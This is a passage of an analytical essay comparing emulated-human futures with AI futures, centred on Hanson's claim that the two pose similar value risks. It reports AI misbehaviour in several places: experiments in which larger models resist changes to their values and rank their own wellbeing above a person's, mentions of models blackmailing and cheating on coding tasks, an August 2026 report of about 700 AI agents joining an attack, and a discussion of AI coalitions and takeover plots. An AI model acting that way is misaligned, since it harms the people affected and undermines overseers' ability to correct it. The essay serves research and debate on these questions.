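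Most people are not sure about either future, so accepting the parity claim should change how much they fear each one. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that an em future would be acceptable and a 20% chance that an AI future would be, and that she treats these as independent. She gives 14% to both being acceptable, 56% to ems alone, 6% to AI alone and 24% to neither. If she then becomes convinced of the parity claim, she has to rule out the case where only ems are acceptable. The remaining cases add up to 44%, so her probability that an AI future would be acceptable rises to 20/44, or 45%, and her probability for an em future falls to 14/44, or 32%.

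| Starting view | Ems acceptable, before and after | AI acceptable, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Confident about ems | 95% → 79% | 20% → 83% |
| Anna | 70% → 32% | 20% → 45% |
| Unsure about ems, gloomy about AI | 50% → 5% | 5% → 10% |

AI ends up slightly ahead of ems in every row because the parity claim allows AI to be better. This is a crude calculation that sorts futures into only two grades and assumes people become completely convinced, which few would. But it shows why the same argument can reassure Hanson and alarm someone else. The person in the last row revises their view of ems a great deal while barely changing their view of AI.

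Hanson can recommend the reassuring reading only to readers who are already fairly confident that an em future would be acceptable. That may be why he spends so much of his defence of ems asking people to see the world as a typical em would. If they try this and still find that future unacceptable, the parity claim gives them a new reason to worry about their own descendants.

A commenter on Grace's post mocked the reassuring reading as implying that, since we can't make future people keep our values, we should be "pretty ok with being murdered" by machines in the next decade. Another commenter replied that this leaves out premise 3, because the AIs in Hanson's argument start out somewhat human-like and keep many of our traits even after they become very strange. The reply is fair to Hanson, but the second commenter also notes that earlier humans wouldn't endorse value drift, so the strangeness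 remains a problem even if it comes slowly.

### Seeking more influence over the future

Carlsmith argues that if the alarming reading is right, and future humans would also create a nearly worthless world, this is a reason to seek more influence over what they do as well, not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

Suppose that human descendants and AI, left to themselves, would each achieve 1% of the best possible future. Handing the future to humans instead of AI would then gain nothing, so anyone working only on that should stop. But finding a way to steer either of them to 50% would gain 49 percentage points. By this reasoning, the parity claim makes it less important who inherits the future and more important whether anyone today can shape what the heirs want.

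Hanson anticipated this in his 2012 comment, where he calls a person who would try it a "value totalitarian." Just as a political totalitarian controls society in detail to prevent unwanted political change, a value totalitarian would do so to prevent unwanted changes in values, and would hold back economic growth until the control was complete. Hanson thinks this would require AI with values that engineers can read and set, and such AI would have to be among the first and most efficient kinds. Either every team would then have to install approved values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. He doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would take. He also observes that people who happily teach values to children are revolted by the idea of brainwashing them so thoroughly that they can never question what they were taught. He still says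 the option deserves consideration.

The person who reposted the comment objected to the comparison with brainwashing. A child exists before anyone teaches it, but engineers choosing between a friendly AI and an unfriendly one are deciding which mind to make. If making the friendly one counts as brainwashing, so does making the unfriendly one. Calling something a descendant doesn't settle how to treat it either, since people could call a computer virus their descendant and still be right to delete it.

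This objection is strong for AI but weaker for ems, which complicates the parity claim. An em has a character before anyone edits it, so preventing it from ever changing its mind looks much more like brainwashing than doing the same to an AI. Even if ems and AI are equally likely to drift, preventing the drift may be far more acceptable in AI.

### Whether anyone has ever been in control

Garfinkel thinks we don't control the future now, although talk of losing control suggests that we do. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would displace foraging, or that states, slavery and epidemics would spread, and nobody really chose the modern world either. He thinks no generation gets to choose what comes next as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift. He gives Hanson's em world as a detailed example of a future with many features that most people today wouldn't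 endorse.

He suggests three clearer things that people might mean: even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might have a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things permanently, and waste it. He illustrates the difference with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulation. These humans may have no less control over the distant future than foragers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have much less control over their own lives.

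An em world could fail in all of these ways without any AI in it, and Garfinkel notes that AI could cause the same failures even if every system did what its users intended. He compares a missed chance to coordinate on AI with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, which failed because of politics, not the design of the bomb. He concludes that people who assume aligned AI would nearly guarantee a future under human control may underestimate the importance of other work, such as research on cooperation.

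One commenter argued that AI differs from farming because it will soon take control of the future one way or another. On this view, humanity may never have controlled its future, and shaping AI is our first and last chance to do so. The commenter admitted that this is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one chance among several, but thought it might still justify most work on AI risk because so much would be at stake if it were true.

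Ems could also offer such a chance, since a group of loyal copies that reset themselves could enforce the same values for a very long time. So "first and last" may be too strong, unless AI comes well before ems, which now looks likely. Garfinkel separates how bad an outcome is from how much freedom people have to choose it, while Hanson tends to treat these as one question. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers. This could be true even if we have at least as much freedom to choose the outcome as they had.

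### Trusting other people

In his next essay, Carlsmith extends the argument about fragile value to humans. If a powerful mind can ruin the future because its values are slightly wrong, that mind may not have to be artificial. Other people's values differ from mine too, and if someone else had enough power to rebuild the world around theirs, the result might be nearly worthless to me. Anyone who fears AI for this reason should be nervous about other humans as well.

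People with this fear of AI often hope that humans would agree if they knew more and thought for longer. Perhaps they would, but people's values also depend on their circumstances. Someone who reflects while rich and calm may reach different conclusions from someone who reflects while poor and frightened, and it's hard to say whose conclusions are the real human values.

No human today has enough power to fill the world with their own preferences, but a person whose emulated copies won a tenth of all jobs might come close without seizing anything. Anyone who accepts an em future but rejects an AI future has to believe that hundreds of billions of copies of a stranger are safer than a machine trained to be agreeable. That may well be true, but it needs an argument.

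Taken to the extreme, this line of thought gives each of us a reason to grab power before anyone else does, which would be disastrous if many people acted on it. The more hopeful response is to make sure nobody gets that much power. People with quite different values live together now partly because each controls only a small share of the world and can do as they like with it. If power stays divided, people with bad values can ruin only their own share.

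### Children and other newcomers

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett applies this tolerance to AI. He expects AIs to think like us in many respects, even if they are built differently. He would bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and let them have some control of the future, just as he would let human children have some even if they don't share his exact values. He strongly disagrees with many living people but still respects their rights. He thinks that favouring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

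His comparison with children raises a problem for anyone who objects to AI because it would dilute their influence, since population growth does that too. The world's population has grown from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to more than 8 billion now, so someone alive that whole time has lost more than two-thirds of her share of humanity's decisions. Hardly anyone regards that as a catastrophe, or thinks she would have been entitled to prevent it by stopping other people from having children.

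The best answer is that newcomers can shrink each person's share without changing what the population as a whole wants. Suppose everyone has equal influence. If a fraction q of the present H people hold some value, and N newcomers arrive of whom a fraction r hold it, the new share is

(qH + rN) / (H + N).

If r equals q, the share stays the same however many newcomers there are. Suppose there are 8 billion people, 80% of whom care about honesty. Adding 3 billion children, 75% of whom care about it, lowers the share to 79%. Adding 100 billion AIs instead, 40% of whom care about it, lowers the share to 43%. Someone can therefore accept population growth and still object to the AIs, because the objection is to both the number of newcomers and how much their values differ.

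Children also arrive slowly enough for older people to teach them and get used to them. A population of AIs or ems could double many times before anyone noticed what its members valued. Barnett's proposal looks much safer, for both AIs and ems, if law or cost limits their numbers. If every copy had a vote, whoever copied themselves fastest would soon gain power.

This answer doesn't refute Barnett, because it depends on r, and he expects AIs to be a lot like us. If he is right, a large population of AIs would change little. The disagreement is therefore about premise 3.

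### Hanson's later worries about culture

Hanson has since become much more worried about human culture. By Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson's most confident prediction in his conversation with Grace was that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. According to the summary of Daniel Faggella's interview *Robin Hanson - A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he now warns that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt that once made civilisations robust. Both statements can be true, because the descendants who last will have to be well adapted but may not descend from our present civilisation.

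This changes his attitude to human descendants more than his attitude to AI. In 2012 he treated changing values as a problem parents had always lived with. He now thinks that cultures can drift into habits that make them decline, and has said he would be a bit more optimistic about solving this if human-level AI or ems arrived before our civilisation fell. So he still accepts the parity claim, and if anything he has moved toward fearing humans more. But he judges successors by whether they can adapt and last. That standard won't reassure someone who fears AI because it might succeed brilliantly at something worthless, since the joyless workers in Bostrom's scenario would easily meet it.

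## Differences between ems and AI that could break the parity

An em inherits all the loves, fears and resentments of the person it was copied from. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, starts as a network of random numbers. Its developers train it to predict human writing and then reward it for answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Hanson expects this training to produce minds with roughly human values, and the parity claim depends heavily on whether he is right.

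### Learning values from outside

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AIs to share our world, so are giving them tendencies to value friendship, art, law and liberty. He expects these AIs to pass the same tendencies on when they help build better ones.

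Hanson means "descendants" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says Darwinian theory covers anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency. Even a novel is a descendant of its author, though not a very promising one, because it needs people to reproduce it. One reader replied that stretching the word gives nobody a reason to care about AIs, since instinct and tradition taught people to care about biological children. Whether AIs would want what people want matters much more than whether they count as descendants.

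Hanson does offer a mechanism for that. In Lantz's paraphrase, adults pressure children to act as if they shared adult values, and eventually the children do share them. Companies have a reason to pressure AIs in the same way, because an AI that acts as if it shares its customers' values is a better product.

Hanson argues that developers will train AIs to fit the human economy, so the AIs will have values like ours. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too quick. A job mostly constrains what someone does at work, so a shop assistant who likes the customers and one who only wants the wages may serve equally well. The difference may not show until they have a chance to steal from the till.

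Unlike language models, children also start out with the capacity to feel pain, hunger and affection, as the adults raising them do. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, points out that an AI can't work out that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to build a model of people from the outside. That model could become extremely accurate without the AI sharing any of the feelings it predicts. An em doesn't have this problem, because its brain model includes the machinery that made the original person wince.

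Hanson replies, again in Lantz's paraphrase, that people don't know their own fundamental values. They can't tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse, so they are in a poor position to say that an AI's values are wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty about an AI's motives, but an em would at least have the same deepest motives as its original, however obscure those are.

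Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we can predict very little about what an AI will eventually want from how it was trained. Natural selection "trained" humans to find food and have children, and they ended up liking artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson replies, much as he did in 2012, that this argument proves far too much, because it would also lead us to expect joyless and murderous human descendants. Some people told him that humans are less pliable than AIs, but he thinks the difference is much smaller than they do.

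A commenter on his post answered with an analogy. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but a good engineer can change an engine without breaking it. Likewise, beings who love fun can deliberately make other beings who love fun, whereas random changes will ruin the design. Copying a brain preserves its design at first, but employers who then select and edit the copies are more like engineers rebuilding the engine for some other purpose. The analogy is therefore a much stronger reason to trust the values of unedited ems than those of edited ones.

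Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution. (They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.) Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which is closer to how a brain learns. A child raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending at interest is immoral, for example, will very probably think so too.

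They also observe that humans do all the things Yudkowsky and Soares give as examples of alien behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that learned from human writing would probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its values were. Their point about learning is stronger, and it gives Hanson some of the support that Carlsmith found missing. But it doesn't show that a network that learns to judge as people do will also care as people do.

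### What experiments find in AI values

Researchers can now test some of this directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's preferences fit together into something like a system of values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average score μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of a model choosing x over y was

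P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 1 higher than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. When such scores fit the data well, a single ranking explains most of the model's choices.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, the chance of finding a preference cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) fell below 1%. Larger models also had more similar preferences, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on much the same text.

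One study found, alarmingly, that GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to future changes in their values. These are not the values of a paperclip maximiser, but the researchers wrote the list of outcomes, so the test couldn't reveal a desire for something they hadn't thought to include.

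Later experiments suggest that these values are less settled than they first appeared. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. Over more than 1.2 million choices, the models kept roughly the same order of priorities, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. After a shift of that size, a model that had treated two lives in one region as equal to one in another might require about five. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to context when ranking countries, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least.

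Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same unrelated outcome. On average, models passed this test for 59.5% of the sets of seven. Larger models did not reliably do better, but letting a model reason before answering usually helped.

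| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict because one small dip fails the whole set. Seven different choice rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so the models clearly respond to what makes an outcome better. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. To use these results against AI, we would also want to know how people score, because people are inconsistent too.

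Hanson's claim that AIs will pass human values on to later AIs is harder to test. The nearest experiment is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), which let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts across 54 runs, one of which went through more than a hundred revisions. But the models' networks never changed, and the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. An em that repeatedly rewrote a list of its resolutions would probably also keep most of its values.

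One result resembles Hanson's forecast for ems. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested how ten models choose between competing human values. Under pressure, the models tended to give less weight to pleasure and more to security and goals, much as Hanson expects of people who become poor. But the models may simply have learned from human writing how people under pressure talk.

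These experiments support Hanson's claim that AIs would start out with recognisably human concerns, but they don't show that AIs would hold those concerns deeply. Somebody deciding whether to copy a person can look at decades of her conduct, including times when honesty was against her interests and she thought nobody would find out what she did. The evidence about models comes mostly from their answers to hypothetical choices. Mazeika and colleagues also checked some open-ended answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models gave their top-rated option a little over 60% of the time, but these scenarios were hypothetical too.

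### Consciousness

Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron replacement argument, the best argument that ems would be conscious, starts from a conscious person. It doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the model isn't a copy of anyone. Even if functionalism is right, it doesn't settle whether any present AI is organised in the way consciousness requires.

An AI model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of what it feels. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's claim to be friendly tells us little, because its developers trained it until it produced such claims. The same goes for a claim to be happy. A model trained on millions of descriptions of joy can produce another without feeling any. An em's descriptions of joy, however, would come from processes that match those behind the original person's descriptions.

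In some of his runs, Stroganov told models to make themselves happier. He sorted the contents of the prompts they wrote, and the themes included self-acceptance, self-love and self-trust. We would expect roughly these themes from a conscious being seeking happiness, but also from an unconscious program trained on a lot of self-help books.

Looking inside a model avoids some of this difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity. In larger models, the probes' predictions came close to the scores fitted to the models' choices, so these models seem to rank outcomes internally. But such a ranking doesn't show that a model enjoys anything, since a chess program also ranks positions internally and few people think it enjoys winning.

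Hanson is not very worried that AIs might lack consciousness. In Lantz's paraphrase of Hanson's conversation with Grace, Hanson suggests adding an "experience" module to every AI. Customers who cared about consciousness would want AIs that at least seemed conscious, and making them conscious might be the easiest way to achieve that. He guesses that people would pay at least 5% more for a conscious assistant or cook. Grace doubts that a module could add joy so cheaply, and thinks some customers might prefer servants who feel nothing. Her doubts look stronger now that language models can write convincingly about feelings without anybody having tried to make them conscious. If a company can sell AIs that seem conscious, it has little reason to pay to make them conscious, especially when nobody can tell the difference.

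Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully designed it to, but don't expect joy to arise by accident. Hanson thinks joy and happiness are probably common among minds, though neither side can check its view.

Uncertainty about consciousness could matter a great deal to the comparison. Suppose somebody gives ems an 80% chance of being conscious and AIs a 20% chance, and thinks their lives would otherwise be equally good. She should expect four times as much welfare from the em world, or four times as much suffering if she thinks both would live in misery. Doubts about AI consciousness therefore favour ems only for people who believe em lives would be worth living.

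### What would happen to living humans

Hanson expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs, as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson too readily assumes that these restraints would still work once AIs held most of the hard power. The same doubt applies to ems. If nearly all the police and soldiers were ems, humans would keep their rights only as long as the ems chose to enforce them.

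Hanson thinks it is a mistake to treat AIs as rivals before they exist. In Quillette, he compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed and kill them. He argues that there is no Earth side to favour, because nobody lives in space yet, and that the settlers would be our descendants. This argument works for someone who cares mainly about having descendants somewhere, but it is much less reassuring to someone who expects to be living on Earth if the settlers attack.

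Humans could also lose their position without any attack. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and former team lead at Anthropic, calls this gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper he co-wrote. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%.

He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Once machines do both jobs better, citizens become an expense. Most people would then live on government payments and have plenty of time to campaign for larger ones. If the total is fixed, a larger payment to one group means less for others. Governments would have more reason to restrict protest and less reason to let people move about freely, since nobody would need to get to work. This could happen even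 if every AI did exactly what its user told it to.

Wiblin objected that if humans own the machines, the profits go to humans. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power, and many of their successors are figureheads. He fears that humans would likewise be nominally in charge of an enormous economy they didn't understand.

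Duvenaud doesn't expect humans to become poor straight away. They might live in luxury for a long time, until the machine economy grew so much that land or energy became scarce. Suppose a human's income grows by 5% a year while the price of energy grows by 10%. If she can afford ten times the energy she needs today, she will run short in about fifty years, even though her income will have grown elevenfold. By then, he says, others might think it decadent to keep an acre for a few dozen humans when the same resources could support millions of more admirable virtual beings. He admits he has no decisive argument, and that humans might go on collecting a small rent forever.

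Almost none of this depends on whether the new workers come from scanned brains. But ems would remember human parents and friends, and many would want to protect them. That would help most in the early months, because fast ems would soon have centuries of experience, and their old attachments might not last that long.

Ems could also make a stronger claim on human property than AIs could. An em could argue in court that it is a person, that it shares a past with living humans, and that the energy one human uses could run a thousand people like it. If the law treats AIs as property, they can't make that argument, and their owners keep whatever they produce. This gives living humans at least one reason to prefer AI to ems, though the protection depends on the law being kept and enforced.

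### Whether copies act together

Living humans would be in more danger if ems or AIs acted as a group. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett argues that AIs are not a natural coalition. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Barnett expects the same of AIs. He also notes that anyone planning a violent takeover has to tell others, any of whom might expose the plan. An AI whose job was to catch deception would have no special reason to join the plotters just because they were also AIs.

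METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack in July. The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can act together against people's interests, but it doesn't show that they regard humans as a common enemy, and about 500 of them took no part. Barnett's claim about natural coalitions could be true and still give little protection, because a group can do a lot of damage without a shared identity.

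His point about exposure also works less well for copies. Suppose each of 700 recruits has a 1% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand. But if all 700 are copies of one mind in the same situation, they may all decide the same way, and then the chance that nobody reports it is 99%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between. The experiments by Trhlik and colleagues suggest that copies of one model might disagree when working on different tasks.

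All of this applies to ems at least as much. Members of a copy clan would share a past and a temperament, and a superorganism would go further by selecting for loyalty. Ems may still be safer in one respect, because an em economy would draw on about a thousand different people, while a few companies build most of the leading AI models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of those models become more alike as the models grow. Uniting against humans would probably be harder for a thousand rival clans than for a handful of similar models, unless one clan got far ahead.

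Someone who replied to Barnett's comment doubted that rivalry among AIs would help humans much. Unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side, the result might be the same for us whether or not they were united.

### Whether the starting point lasts

Even if ems start out much closer to us than AIs do, competition would act on both and might eventually push them towards the same values. Duvenaud told Wiblin that evolutionary pressure favours "locust-like" beings that pursue growth for its own sake. Hanson expects more interesting beings and, in Lantz's paraphrase, calls the paperclip maximiser a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would favour.

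A made-up example shows when the starting point matters. Suppose an em world starts with 90% of the value of the best possible future, an AI world starts with 30%, and competition halves both values in every era.

| Eras passed | Em world | AI world | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

After five eras, the em world is still three times as good as the AI world, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to about 0.02. The starting point matters as much as ever if we judge by the ratio, but hardly at all if we judge by the gap, because both worlds have lost nearly all their value.

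The gap is usually the better guide to how much effort the choice deserves, as long as the scores measure the whole value of each era. If they measure only how good an average life is, we also have to multiply the gap by the number of lives. Suppose that in each era the population grows tenfold and the gap per life halves. The total gap then grows fivefold per era, and after five eras it is more than three thousand times larger than at the start. The same shrinking scores can therefore make the choice between ems and AI trivial or very important, depending on whether they measure total value or value per life.

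Competition might also pull both worlds towards a fixed level instead of zero. If that level is 0.2 and each era halves the distance to it, the em world reaches 0.22 after five eras and the AI world 0.20. Hanson's case for parity is strongest here, because the two worlds end up close in ratio as well as in absolute terms.

The two worlds may also change at different speeds. If the em world loses half its value every era but the AI world loses only a tenth, the AI world is ahead after two eras, by 0.243 to 0.225. This could happen if AI values were easier to hold fixed. Mazeika and colleagues propose rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. Developers can try this on a model far more easily than anyone could on a scanned brain, which nobody designed.

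Hanson's account of values suggests that ems' head start over AIs would last longest in values that matter little economically. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Grace that many values have a function and should persist as long as the function does. Others are "spandrels", by-products that evolution never selected for. Competition would probably give ems and AIs similar versions of the useful values, such as keeping promises to trading partners. It would have less effect on habits that barely help or hurt, so an em might still hum while it worked long after its clan had given up holidays. Values of this kind would depend more on where each population began.

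Carlsmith understands Hanson to expect a diverse future that keeps various legacies of the present, and asks whether we would care about those legacies. Hanson asks in turn how specific the things we want to keep must be. Most of us could accept the loss of a song if people still liked the genre, or of a genre if they still liked music. Some could accept the loss of music itself if people had another difficult, expressive art to enjoy. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. The less specific the thing we want to keep, the more likely AIs would keep it as well as ems.

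Starting values could matter most by affecting whether anyone limits the competition. Ems who still cared about play and friendship would have a reason to agree on limits before competition eroded those values. Doing so after one era would keep 0.45 of the best future instead of 0.028. AIs might also want to stop the drift, since larger models already oppose changes to their values, but stopping after one era would preserve 0.15.
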